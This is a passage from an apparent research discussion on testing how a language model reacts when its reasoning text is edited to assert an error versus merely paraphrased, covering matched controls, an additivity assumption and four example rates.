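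We could instead choose a paraphrase that is as improbable as the edit. The two would still differ in why they are improbable, because the paraphrase has odd wording while the edit asserts an error. A model can continue as before after the paraphrase and still recalculate after the edit.

The additivity assumption can be tested on problems where the model sometimes makes the error on its own. From the same prefix, a researcher can measure all four rates: the original content and the changed content, each in the model's words and in the editor's. In the opening example these are 0.90, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.60, and the effect of foreignness differs between the two contents. If the effect were similar for both contents across many such problems, there would be some reason to trust the matched control on problems where the model never makes the error. Extrapolating would still be risky, because those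 tend to be the easy problems, on which a model can most readily recalculate.
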